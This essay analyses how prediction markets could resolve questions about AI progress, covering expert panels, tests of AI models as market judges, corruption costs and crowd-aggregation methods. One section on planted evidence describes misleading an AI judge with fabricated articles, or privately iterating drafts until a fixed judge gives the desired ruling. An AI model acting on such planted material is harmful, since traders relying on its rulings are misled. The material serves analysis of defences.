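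In February 2026, the companies jointly stated that their definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. The April agreement seems to have ended both. Microsoft describes OpenAI's remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison infers from this that the clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports without qualification that the clause is gone.

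Brockman's remarks about AGI came just over four months later, at a launch that OpenAI described as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A formal declaration of AGI would have triggered the panel's review and put Microsoft's revenue at risk under the October terms, but the April terms keep OpenAI's payments to Microsoft the same whatever OpenAI says about AGI.

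A forecasting platform that relies on somebody else's judge needs a replacement ready in case that judge is abolished. Suppose that in late 2025 a forecaster saw a 50% chance that OpenAI would declare AGI by the end of 2028, a 60% chance that the panel would then agree, and a 70% chance that the panel would still exist. Her forecast that the panel would confirm the declaration would have been 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%. She could have been right about the technology and the experts' opinion and still lost, because the two companies could agree to abolish the panel at any time.

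### When the experts are also traders

Finance has used expert committees for longer. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company or country defaults on its debt, and it is often debatable whether an event counts as a default. Committees of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, an industry body, vote on these cases. Their members are major participants in the market.

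Critics have accused the committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions, according to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. The paper calls the association's 2024 review "remarkably candid" about the difficulties. Traders accuse UMA's voters of the same faults. Replacing a large anonymous vote with a small expert panel does not remove conflicts of interest if the experts also hold positions.

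Finding disinterested members for an expert panel on AI would be as hard as finding disinterested people to review disputed votes. A platform could publish the members' interests and require each of them to sign a written opinion. Outsiders could then check whether a member had used one definition of AGI for a friend's company and another for its rival, though this wouldn't make any member neutral.

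### Fixing the model and the prompt in advance

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes in the a16z crypto essay that platforms use an AI model as the judge. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm, and advises blockchain projects, so he has an interest in the subject. His scheme works as follows:

1. When a market opens, its creator specifies the rules, an exact version of a language model, the prompt it will receive and the information sources it may use.
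2. The creator records these choices on a blockchain, so that nobody can quietly change them.
3. Traders inspect the arrangement and stay away if they don't like it.
4. When the question is due, the chosen model reads the evidence and gives a ruling, which determines who gets paid.

Hall argues that a model has no tokens or bets and cannot take a bribe. He concedes that it will make mistakes but thinks traders can allow for them if they know which model will judge. In his words, "it has to be predictable." Traders can test the model on invented evidence before they bet.

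Predictable rulings from a model are enough for a fair bet but not for a useful forecast. If everyone knows that the model treats any press release containing the word "AGI" as proof, the price will only forecast whether such a press release will appear. The prompt's writer also has to define the terms, because the model will interpret any undefined term, and its interpretation might change with slight changes to the prompt.

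A market that opens in 2026 and closes at the end of 2028 also needs the same model to be available more than two years later, and a record on a blockchain can't force a company to keep running an old model. The platform could avoid this problem by storing a copy of a model whose weights are public, but by 2028 that model would be far less capable than the systems it was judging.

### Three models and 1,189 questions

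*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested how well models settle questions from Kalshi markets that closed after May 2025. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model then read the same sources, and each gave a yes or no, a confidence level and its reasons. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others.

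| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three independent answers | 82.9% |
| The same, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Majority after the models read each other's reasons | 76.1% |

Always answering No would have been correct 59% of the time. The 1,189 questions came from only 703 markets, but counting each market once changes the results only slightly. An answer counted as correct if it matched Kalshi's own ruling, so a model that treated "Warner Brothers" as "Warner Bros" would have been marked wrong.

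Adding two more models barely helped because all three tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three were wrong on 114 questions. If three models with the same accuracies had made independent mistakes, all three would have been wrong on about seven questions, and a majority would have been right about 91% of the time.

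Some of those shared mistakes involved missing evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500, an American share index, would pass a certain level by the end of 2025. It did, but the search had found only old forecasts, and all three models answered No because nothing confirmed the event. Another question was whether the first budget bill of its kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The models correctly concluded that the cuts would probably be large enough, but all three answered No because no source stated that the bill had become law.

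In the running example, because of this tendency, models like these would probably rule that AI systems were not doing most of a laboratory's research if the laboratory kept its records closed. A laboratory that wanted that ruling could therefore probably get it by withholding its records.

Agreement was still a useful warning sign when combined with the models' stated confidence:

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct |
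|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, average confidence above 0.91 | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota proposes letting the models settle the first group, which is 563 questions or 47% of the total, and sending the rest to people. The models got about 12 of the 563 wrong, an accuracy of 97.9%. The cut-off of 0.91 is the median confidence across the whole set of questions, so a platform should test it on new ones before relying on that accuracy.

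The results by subject are less encouraging for forecasts about AI. Weighted voting was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of the 50 questions about companies. With so few company questions, the true figure could easily be 14 points higher or lower. The models got six of the only ten science and technology questions right. A platform that used Kota's rule for AI markets might end up sending most of them to human judges.

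### Did debate make the models worse?

Kota blames the fall to 76% on confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers, but the detailed results don't support this. Out of 3,567 individual answers, the models changed only 88 after reading each other's reasons. Of those, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers.

Most of the gap existed before the debate began. In the debate experiment, the models' first answers were unanimous on 1,002 questions, and 80.2% of those answers were correct. In the independent experiment, the models were unanimous on 978 questions, and 88.3% of those answers were correct. The models and evidence were supposed to be the same in both experiments, so something else must have differed, possibly the wording of the prompts.

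Persuasion may have had a small effect on the OpenAI model, which abandoned 26 correct answers and corrected 16 wrong ones. DeepSeek's model abandoned three and corrected nine. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether debate helps or harms AI judges in general. If a change of prompt did cause the gap, that is a concern for Hall's scheme, because a market creator who committed to a poor prompt at the start could not change it later.

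### Agreement with UMA

Kota reports that Chainlink Labs, which builds oracles, earlier tested a GPT-4o-based system on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes and found it 89.3% accurate. It was right on 99.7% of sports questions and 84.3% of political ones. Every market had more than $100,000 in trading volume, so news coverage was probably plentiful. The researchers also didn't exclude events that the model might have seen in training.

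UMA has its own bot, which can answer "too early" when there is little evidence. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another. The bot also compares its answers with Polymarket's live prices, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes. But if a platform let the price influence the ruling, traders would partly be betting on a price they had set themselves.

Wen and colleagues asked five models with web access to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had since received a final answer. They ran each model three times on every question and used its most common answer.

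| Model | Agreed with the final answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 71.4% |

Qwen Max and Claude were very consistent across the three attempts on about 96% of questions, and DeepSeek on about 88%. A platform that ran its judge only once would sometimes get a ruling that a second run would reverse.

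Wen and colleagues describe these figures as agreement with UMA, which can differ from accuracy. If UMA's answers were right in 90% of the markets, a model that agreed with 90% of them could be right anywhere between 80% and 100% of the time. In the market on Zelensky's suit, a No answer counted as agreement whether or not No was the better reading.

The answers may also have been easier to find than one would expect for disputed markets. Wen and colleagues told the models in the prompt to use only information from before UMA's decision, but had no way to enforce this, so a model could have read a news report of the result. They also give the typical history of a disputed market as "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved". On Polymarket, a market with that history usually closed without a deciding vote by UMA's token holders.

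All the models in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer ones should be better at searching and make fewer mistakes about dates, which caused many of the errors. Better search won't help when the two sides agree on every fact, as they did in the dispute over Zelensky's jacket.

### Planted evidence

People can mislead a judge that relies on the internet by publishing false information there. Hall describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine that was due to resolve according to a particular online map, which somebody allegedly edited to change the result. He expects that planting a story in a major newspaper would be expensive but smaller outlets would be easier targets, so he recommends using many different sources. An attacker could also try to corrupt a model's training data, though this would have to happen long before the market opened and might not work.

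Using several models as judges offers little protection against false information if they all read the same pages. In Kota's experiment, all three judges would have read an article planted among the ten sources. If it had misled them all, their agreement would have made the false answer look more reliable.

Fixing the model and prompt in advance also lets an attacker run the same judge privately and rewrite a misleading article until the judge gives the desired ruling. UMA's bot costs about half a cent per question. At that price, an attacker could test 1,000 drafts for about $5. The platform could keep part of the prompt or the list of sources secret until the end, but traders would then have to trust whoever held the secret.

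With AI questions, the most influential evidence may be a company's own publicity rather than planted material. A company that wants people to believe it has built AGI can publish test results and give interviews, and dozens of news sites will repeat them. A search for ten sources might then return ten versions of the same press release. Hall's example of a hard case is Venezuela's presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders didn't know whether "official information" or a "consensus of credible reporting" should prevail. Polymarket's market on OpenAI and AGI relies on the same two kinds of source, and a model judging it would need clear instructions for resolving conflicts between them.

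### When a company's model rules on the company

Hall's argument that a model has no stake in the outcome is weakest on questions about AI, because the company that trained the model can have a lot to gain. It also decides how the model learns to talk about the company, its competitors and terms such as "AGI".

AI models are already close to judging questions about their own developers. Kalshi lists a market on whether Anthropic will win its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic win its lawsuit against the Pentagon?* shows that Kalshi's staff will settle it. If they follow their usual process, Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, will check their answer. The risk here is small because two people decide first and a court's judgment is public. It would be larger if Claude were the only judge of whether Anthropic had automated most of its research.

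Fixing the model before the market opens helps somewhat, because the company can't retrain it in response to the bet, but it doesn't remove any existing bias. A platform could exclude the models of any company the question concerns. On AGI, though, nearly every leading developer is either the subject of the question or a rival of the subject. Combining several companies' models would reduce any one company's influence, but the models may share blind spots, as Kota's three models did.

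A platform can easily test an AI judge for bias by replacing the company's name in the evidence with a competitor's and requesting a second ruling. If Claude finds that Anthropic's records show AI doing most of the research, but finds the opposite when the same records carry OpenAI's name, the platform should find another judge. The test works best on plain records of who did what. If the evidence describes a famous event, such as the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model would probably recognise the company from the details.

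## What it costs an interested party to buy the answer

Anyone who wants a false answer must spend or risk money to get it, unless the judge already favours that answer. Researchers call the amount the cost of corruption, and it depends on how the platform settles the question and why the person wants the answer.

### Four reasons to want an answer

- A trader owns contracts that pay if the answer is yes. She can gain no more than those contracts pay.
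- A resolver owns contracts and also helps decide the answer, as some voters did in the Iran peace market.
- An insider can bring the outcome about. The president of an AI company can decide whether and when to announce AGI.
- An outsider wants the forecast itself to look high or low. A laboratory that is raising money would like investors to see an 80% chance that AI will soon do most of its research. A campaign for regulation might want the same figure, and a campaign against it a lower one.

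An outsider may not care how the question is settled, because they only need a favorable price while investors or legislators are watching. Politicians have long bet on themselves for this reason.

### How other traders punish a false price

Suppose informed traders put the running question at 30%, and a laboratory wants to hold the price at 45 cents. It has to buy every contract that others will sell at that price. If they sell it a million, it pays $450,000 for contracts worth $300,000 on average. Its expected loss of $150,000 goes to the sellers.

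In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders more when the market price was higher. Prices stayed about as accurate as in markets without manipulators, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which greater uncertainty about a manipulator's target price can make prices more accurate on average. The manipulator's losses make it more profitable to be informed, so more people do the research.

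Porter later co-wrote *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), which reported, in contrast, that well-funded manipulators in the laboratory could mislead people who relied on the price.

The best evidence from a working platform is also less reassuring than the 2006 result. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone in each of 817 markets on Manifold. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

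A manipulator can cheaply push a market's price up by a few points. Manifold's automated market maker holds y Yes contracts and n No contracts, and it sets the price of Yes at n/(n + y). Every trade keeps y × n constant. If the market maker holds 1,000 of each, a manipulator can raise the price from 50% to 55% by spending about 105.5 units on 201 Yes contracts. If 50% was the right price, those contracts are worth 100.5 units on average, so she expects to lose only about 5 units.

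Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Because races are repeated, bettors may have largely agreed on what the odds should be, whereas traders on Manifold may have treated the new price as information. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and in those whose question also appeared on another forecasting platform. A small market on an unusual AI question would have few traders and no matching question elsewhere.

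A manipulator can also do harm without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which people used a market to help them make management decisions. Suspecting manipulation led them to make worse decisions, even when there was none.

### When no outside answer arrives

This correction depends on a later payment based on the true answer. The traders who sold at 45 cents expect to gain 15 cents a contract because they expect somebody to establish that answer. If the market instead pays its closing price and the laboratory holds that price at 45 cents, the laboratory gets its $450,000 back and the sellers earn nothing. This was McCluskey's main worry about self-resolving markets. Even a chance of settlement at the last price, as in Kalshi's Cardi B market, weakens the correction proportionally.

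### Arbiters who may bet

A resolver who holds contracts is harder to deal with than a trader, because she can make her own bet pay. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, designed a market that lets such resolvers take part and pays them enough to stay honest:

1. People trade with an automated market maker. Someone who buys Yes at price p pays a fee of f × p, and someone who sells at that price pays f × (1 − p). The fee is therefore a fixed share of the most the trader could lose.
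2. Trading stops, and m arbiters each report yes or no without seeing the other reports. They may have traded in the market.
3. The platform pairs each arbiter with another. If both say yes, she receives k × (1 − c), and if both say no, k × c. If they disagree, she receives nothing.
4. Each Yes contract pays the share of arbiters who said yes. If 14 out of 20 did, it pays 70 cents.

Step 3 is a form of peer prediction. Like dividing by frequency, it pays more for a match on the rarer report. In the running example, if an arbiter saw evidence for yes, there is a 35.5% chance that another arbiter did too. If she saw evidence for no, that chance is 26.3%. The number c is always halfway between these two probabilities, so here it is 30.9%.

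Freeman and colleagues explain why they chose the midpoint using a market on an opinion poll. Suppose 10% of arbiters read only sources that always say the Republican is ahead, 10% read only sources that always say the Democrat is, and the market closes at 89% for the Democrat. An arbiter who finds that the Democrat leads expects at most 90% of the others to agree. If c were the closing price, she would earn only 0.01k more by telling the truth than by lying. An arbiter who finds that the Republican leads might expect just 10% of the others to say "Democrat", and he would earn 0.79k more by telling the truth. With c at the midpoint of 50%, each of them earns 0.4k more by telling the truth.

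Because of the partial payout in step 4, one arbiter's vote changes the value of each contract by only $1/m. In an all-or-nothing market, a single vote can sometimes change it by $1.

These rules lead to a simple condition. Let δ be the gap between the two probabilities. An arbiter with n Yes contracts who has seen evidence for no gains n/m by lying and loses kδ/2 in peer payments. She is therefore honest, provided the others are, if

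k ≥ 2n / (mδ).

With 20 arbiters and 1,000 contracts, k has to be $100 for a question as clear as who won a basketball final, where δ is close to 1. In the running example, δ is only 0.092, so k has to be about $1,090.

### The fee that keeps arbiters honest

Trading fees have to cover these payments. Let M be the total that traders could lose and B the most that any one arbiter has put at risk. Even if arbiters can trade as often as they like, the fees are sufficient if

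f × M ≥ 2B(1 + f) / (fδ).

The right-hand side contains B(1 + f)/f because that is the largest number of contracts an arbiter can buy with B. Nobody will sell Yes for less than f/(1 + f), since the fee would take the whole price. The number of arbiters doesn't appear because adding arbiters reduces each one's influence but also divides the same money among more people.

The table shows the fee for a market in which no arbiter has more than 0.1% of the money at risk, which would be $5,000 if the total were $5 million.

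| Question | δ | Fee | Fee on a 30-cent Yes contract | Range of possible prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely clear | 1 | 4.6% | 1.4 cents | 4% to 96% |
| Open to interpretation | 0.3 | 8.5% | 2.6 cents | 8% to 92% |
| The running example | 0.092 | 16% | 4.8 cents | 14% to 86% |

In the running example, traders with $5 million at risk would pay about $800,000 in fees. The market also could not show a probability below 14%, so it would be unusable for forecasting unlikely catastrophes.

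Freeman and colleagues consider fees of about 5% realistic, but they reach that figure with milder assumptions. If each person trades only once, such a fee can be enough for a clear question even when one arbiter has 2% of the money at risk. With δ at 0.3, it is enough for an arbiter with 0.5%, if the market maker also keeps prices responsive enough to large trades. They also recommend choosing arbiters after trading ends, so that a manipulator can't build a position in a market he knows he will judge.

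The design also makes traders forecast what arbiters will say rather than what is true. If each arbiter in the running example has seen only one sign, a Yes contract pays about 50 cents when the true answer is yes and 20 cents when it is no. Liu and colleagues left the design out of their comparison of settlement methods because current markets pay only the winning side. Like other peer prediction schemes, the design also has uninformative equilibria that may pay more than honest reporting.

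The fee calculation covers only money inside the market. Suppose an arbiter would receive $2 million from someone else if every arbiter said yes, and a proportionate share if only some did. To keep her honest, the platform might have to offer the arbiters a combined total of up to $4 million on a clear question and up to $44 million in the running example, which is more than any fee on a $5 million market could raise.

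### Employees who bet on their own companies

Bets on AI companies are now large enough to tempt their staff. The Information reported that betting on one new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, and that companies were rushing to stop employees from using confidential information.

OpenAI has fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting *Wired*, reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. Its policies forbid employees to use confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets".

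There may have been more cases. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, going back to March 2023, as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets* adds that 13 new wallets staked $309,486 before the launch of OpenAI's browser. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets, but a lucky outsider could also have opened a new account or bet heavily.

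In the best-documented case, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" after certifying that he understood the company's confidentiality and ethics policies. The bets were on which people would top Google's search rankings for the year (Fortune, 2026), not on AI. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

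Other technology companies are writing rules too. Apple restricted betting by its employees and contractors in a filing, which AppleInsider covered in November in *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

The allegations all concern people who knew something early. Trading on early knowledge is unfair to other traders, but it usually moves the price toward the truth. An employee who can delay a release by a week, or choose the wording of an announcement, could instead make an otherwise wrong forecast come true. No public case shows anyone doing this, and the companies' rules would presumably forbid it.

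### One buyer and five ways to settle the question

Suppose the true answer to the running question is no, but an investor has promised a man $2 million if the platform's answer is yes. The market has $5 million in open interest, and the man owns none of it. If a method produces a forecast instead of a ruling, a final forecast of 90% or more counts as yes. Every number in the third column is invented.

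| Method | What he has to do | Assumed numbers | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed judge | Bribe two members of a panel of three | $750,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Token vote | Pay holders of 65% of the stake to vote yes | $20 million staked; the token loses 10% of its value | $1.3 million |
| Named source | Train a model to do well on the public index that replaced the question | $1 million for staff and computing | $1 million |
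| Peer scoring | Bribe 26 people in each of two groups, so that both medians are 90% or more | 50 people in each group; $5,000 each | $260,000 |
| Self-resolving market | Bribe 17 people to claim encouraging signs | 100 forecasters; $5,000 each | $85,000 |

On these numbers, he makes a profit under every method.

Under peer scoring, an interested party who controls both groups' medians has to pay forecasters only enough to overcome their scruples and compensate them for the risk to their reputations. Each bribed forecaster still matches the other group's median, so the platform pays them in full.

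The self-resolving market's answer is cheaper to buy because the interested party doesn't need a majority. Of 100 forecasters, about 20 would see an encouraging sign. If 17 of the other 80 pretend to have seen one, and everyone believes them, the forecast ends at about 97%. The platform would then pay most of the 17 for moving the forecast toward its final value.

He can also use the open interest to increase his gain. Liu and colleagues point out that contracts on the losing side become very cheap once the true answer is clear. Suppose Yes falls to 5 cents before a token vote. He can buy two million contracts for $100,000 and collect $2 million when the vote goes his way, which raises his total gain to $3.9 million. The same method works with a bribed panel or a manipulated index.

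### Which assumptions change the ranking

The cost of corrupting the token vote depends most on how far the token's price would fall. The holders he needs own $13 million worth, so each percentage point of decline costs him $130,000. If the price falls by less than 2%, the vote is cheaper to corrupt than peer scoring. If it falls by more than about 11.5%, the vote is the most expensive method in the table to corrupt, and above about 15.4%, corrupting it costs more than his original $2 million.

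That calculation assumes he has to compensate holders for the fall. If he doesn't, then at UMA's penalty rates he could make the P + epsilon bribe by promising holders of 65% of the stake only about $17,000 in total, and he would pay nothing if it worked. If he instead bought new tokens and staked them, he would need about $37 million worth, because his tokens would add to the total stake.

The cost of manipulating a self-resolving market depends heavily on whether the other forecasters trust the interested party's recruits. If they ignore the recruits, he has to hold the price up with his own money. Suppose they sell him three million Yes contracts at 90 cents each, for a total of $2.7 million. He gets that money back if the market ends at 90 cents and loses nearly all of it if the price collapses first. The attempt is worthwhile only if he has at least a 57% chance of holding the price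 until the end. In a market settled by the facts, he would be certain to lose the $2.7 million.

The other three figures can fall almost to zero:

- If the named source is a laboratory's own announcement and he runs the laboratory, he needs only a press release. If the source is an index with secret test questions, special training may not work at any price.
- If the peer-scoring platform doesn't check identities, he can add 51 accounts of his own to each group. At an assumed $10 an account, that costs about $1,000.
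- If two panel members already own shares that would rise on a yes, he may not have to pay them. If the judge is an AI model that reads the news, he might need only an assumed $20,000 to plant misleading articles.

The table also leaves out the risk of exposure, which grows with the number of people he approaches. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of reporting him, and a single report ruins the plan after he has paid everyone. He then succeeds 96% of the time with two panel members, 71% with 17 forecasters and 35% with 52. His expected profit is about $420,000 from bribing the panel and $440,000 from bribing the peer-scored groups, even though the panel costs almost six times as much to bribe. His expected profit from the self-resolving market is still about $1.3 million.

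## Whether agreement can stand in for truth

Forecasters can agree on a false answer without anyone paying them to. Peer scoring, self-resolving markets and votes all reward some kind of agreement, so they produce good forecasts only when forecasters tend to agree on the true answer. Whether they do depends on where they got their evidence and whether the question has an answer at all.

### Ten signs or ten copies

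In the running example, suppose ten forecasters each report an encouraging sign, which is 2.5 times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. If the ten signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,537, and raise the probability of yes from 30% to 99.98%. But if all ten forecasters read the same newsletter, their reports count as only one sign, and the correct probability is 51.7%.

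| Separate signs behind the ten reports | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% |
| 2 | 72.8% |
| 3 | 87.0% |
| 5 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

The platform receives the same ten reports in every row, and asking about more laboratories doesn't solve the problem. One group of forecasters could have a perfect source and answer questions about laboratories of which 29% are a yes. A second group could rely on a newsletter that is encouraging about half of the yes laboratories and a fifth of the others, where 30% of the laboratories are a yes. Within each group, the forecasters always agree, and they call 29% of the laboratories "encouraging", so comparing reports can't tell the groups apart. Yet a unanimous "encouraging" means a certain yes in the first group and a 51.7% chance of a yes in the second.

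The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that signals are independent given the answer. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same assumption to guarantee honesty. But traders in an ordinary market can also profit from spotting the copying. If the price reaches 99.98 cents, a trader who knows about the newsletter can sell and expect to make about 48 cents a contract when the answer is known. In a self-resolving market, she profits only if later forecasters believe her.

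### Forecasts of AI progress that missed together

People who forecast AI progress read many of the same papers, leaderboards and forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across all resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones. Taking the median cancelled out many individual errors, but it can't correct an error that most forecasters share.

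Later forecasts were better in some respects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
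| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low, and two were almost exactly right. But when a median is far too low, at least half the forecasters were too low, and the large misses had shared causes. Many people expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because such scores might suggest that their models could carry out attacks.

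The survey gave everyone the same starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains only part of the miss.

Recruiting different kinds of people doesn't necessarily help. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they put some thought into their forecasts.

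In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. For the forecasts to be right, progress would have had to almost stop for more than seven months. Reciprocal scoring would still have given the experts and superforecasters nearly full marks, because their medians were only 0.1 hours apart.

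Someone who worked at METR made the same kind of mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, they revisit their forecasts from 14 January 2026, which already looked much too conservative by March.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecasts were September 2031 for the next solution to one of these problems and December 2059 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

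OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the proof a huge surprise, even though OpenAI had announced 722 mathematical manuscripts in October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

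Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this doesn't prove that 10% was unreasonable. Many of the misses also share one cause, the pace of AI progress, so they count as fewer separate mistakes than they seem. But the shared cause also makes agreement weak evidence here, because if forecasters misjudge the pace, they will be wrong together on many questions, much as Kota's AI judges tended to fail on the same questions.

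### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

When most people are wrong, a minority may still know the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find that answer. As in the Bayesian Truth Serum, each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

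One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

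Votes and confidence are not enough to do this. Prelec and colleagues proved it with idealised versions of two questions, the second being whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
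| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that used only the first three rows would give both questions the same answer, and so get one wrong.

The method would also beat a majority vote in the running example. Suppose people in a large crowd vote yes if they saw an encouraging sign and no if they saw a discouraging one. If the true answer is yes, half will vote yes, so yes can at best tie in a majority vote. But people will have predicted only 31% yes votes on average, so yes is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. If the true answer is no, 20% will vote yes, less than the predicted 28%, so the method selects no.

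The method can correct for knowledge that people know they share. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to price paintings. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 painting was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive paintings are rare, and a vote counts that knowledge once for every voter. The method reduced the share of votes needed to judge a painting expensive from 50% to about 25%. Forecasters who all know that dramatic changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect could bias a vote about AI in the same way.

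Evidence that people don't know they share is harder to correct for. Suppose everyone in the crowd reads the same encouraging newsletter, but each person thinks no one else has seen it. They predict that 35.5% of the votes will be yes, but everyone votes yes. Yes wins by a huge margin, although the evidence gives it a probability of only 51.7%. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can at best find the answer that fits the available evidence. They suggest adding "given current evidence" to the question.

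Manipulators can also exploit the extra prediction. If the true answer in the running example is no, about 38% of the crowd would have to conspire to make yes win a majority vote. Under the surprisingly popular method, about 8% would be enough if they voted yes and predicted that nobody would vote yes. Prelec and colleagues recommend discouraging false predictions by using the truth serum to set payments.

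### Results on facts and on future events

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. Where people had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

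Those questions already had answers, but Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on future events in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* and compared it with forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight.

| Events and forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct | FiveThirtyEight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
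| 216 American football games, students | 54% | 51% | 62% |
| The same games, students with the best quiz scores | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| 110 US elections, online workers | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| The same elections, workers with the best quiz scores | 80% | 83% | 86% |
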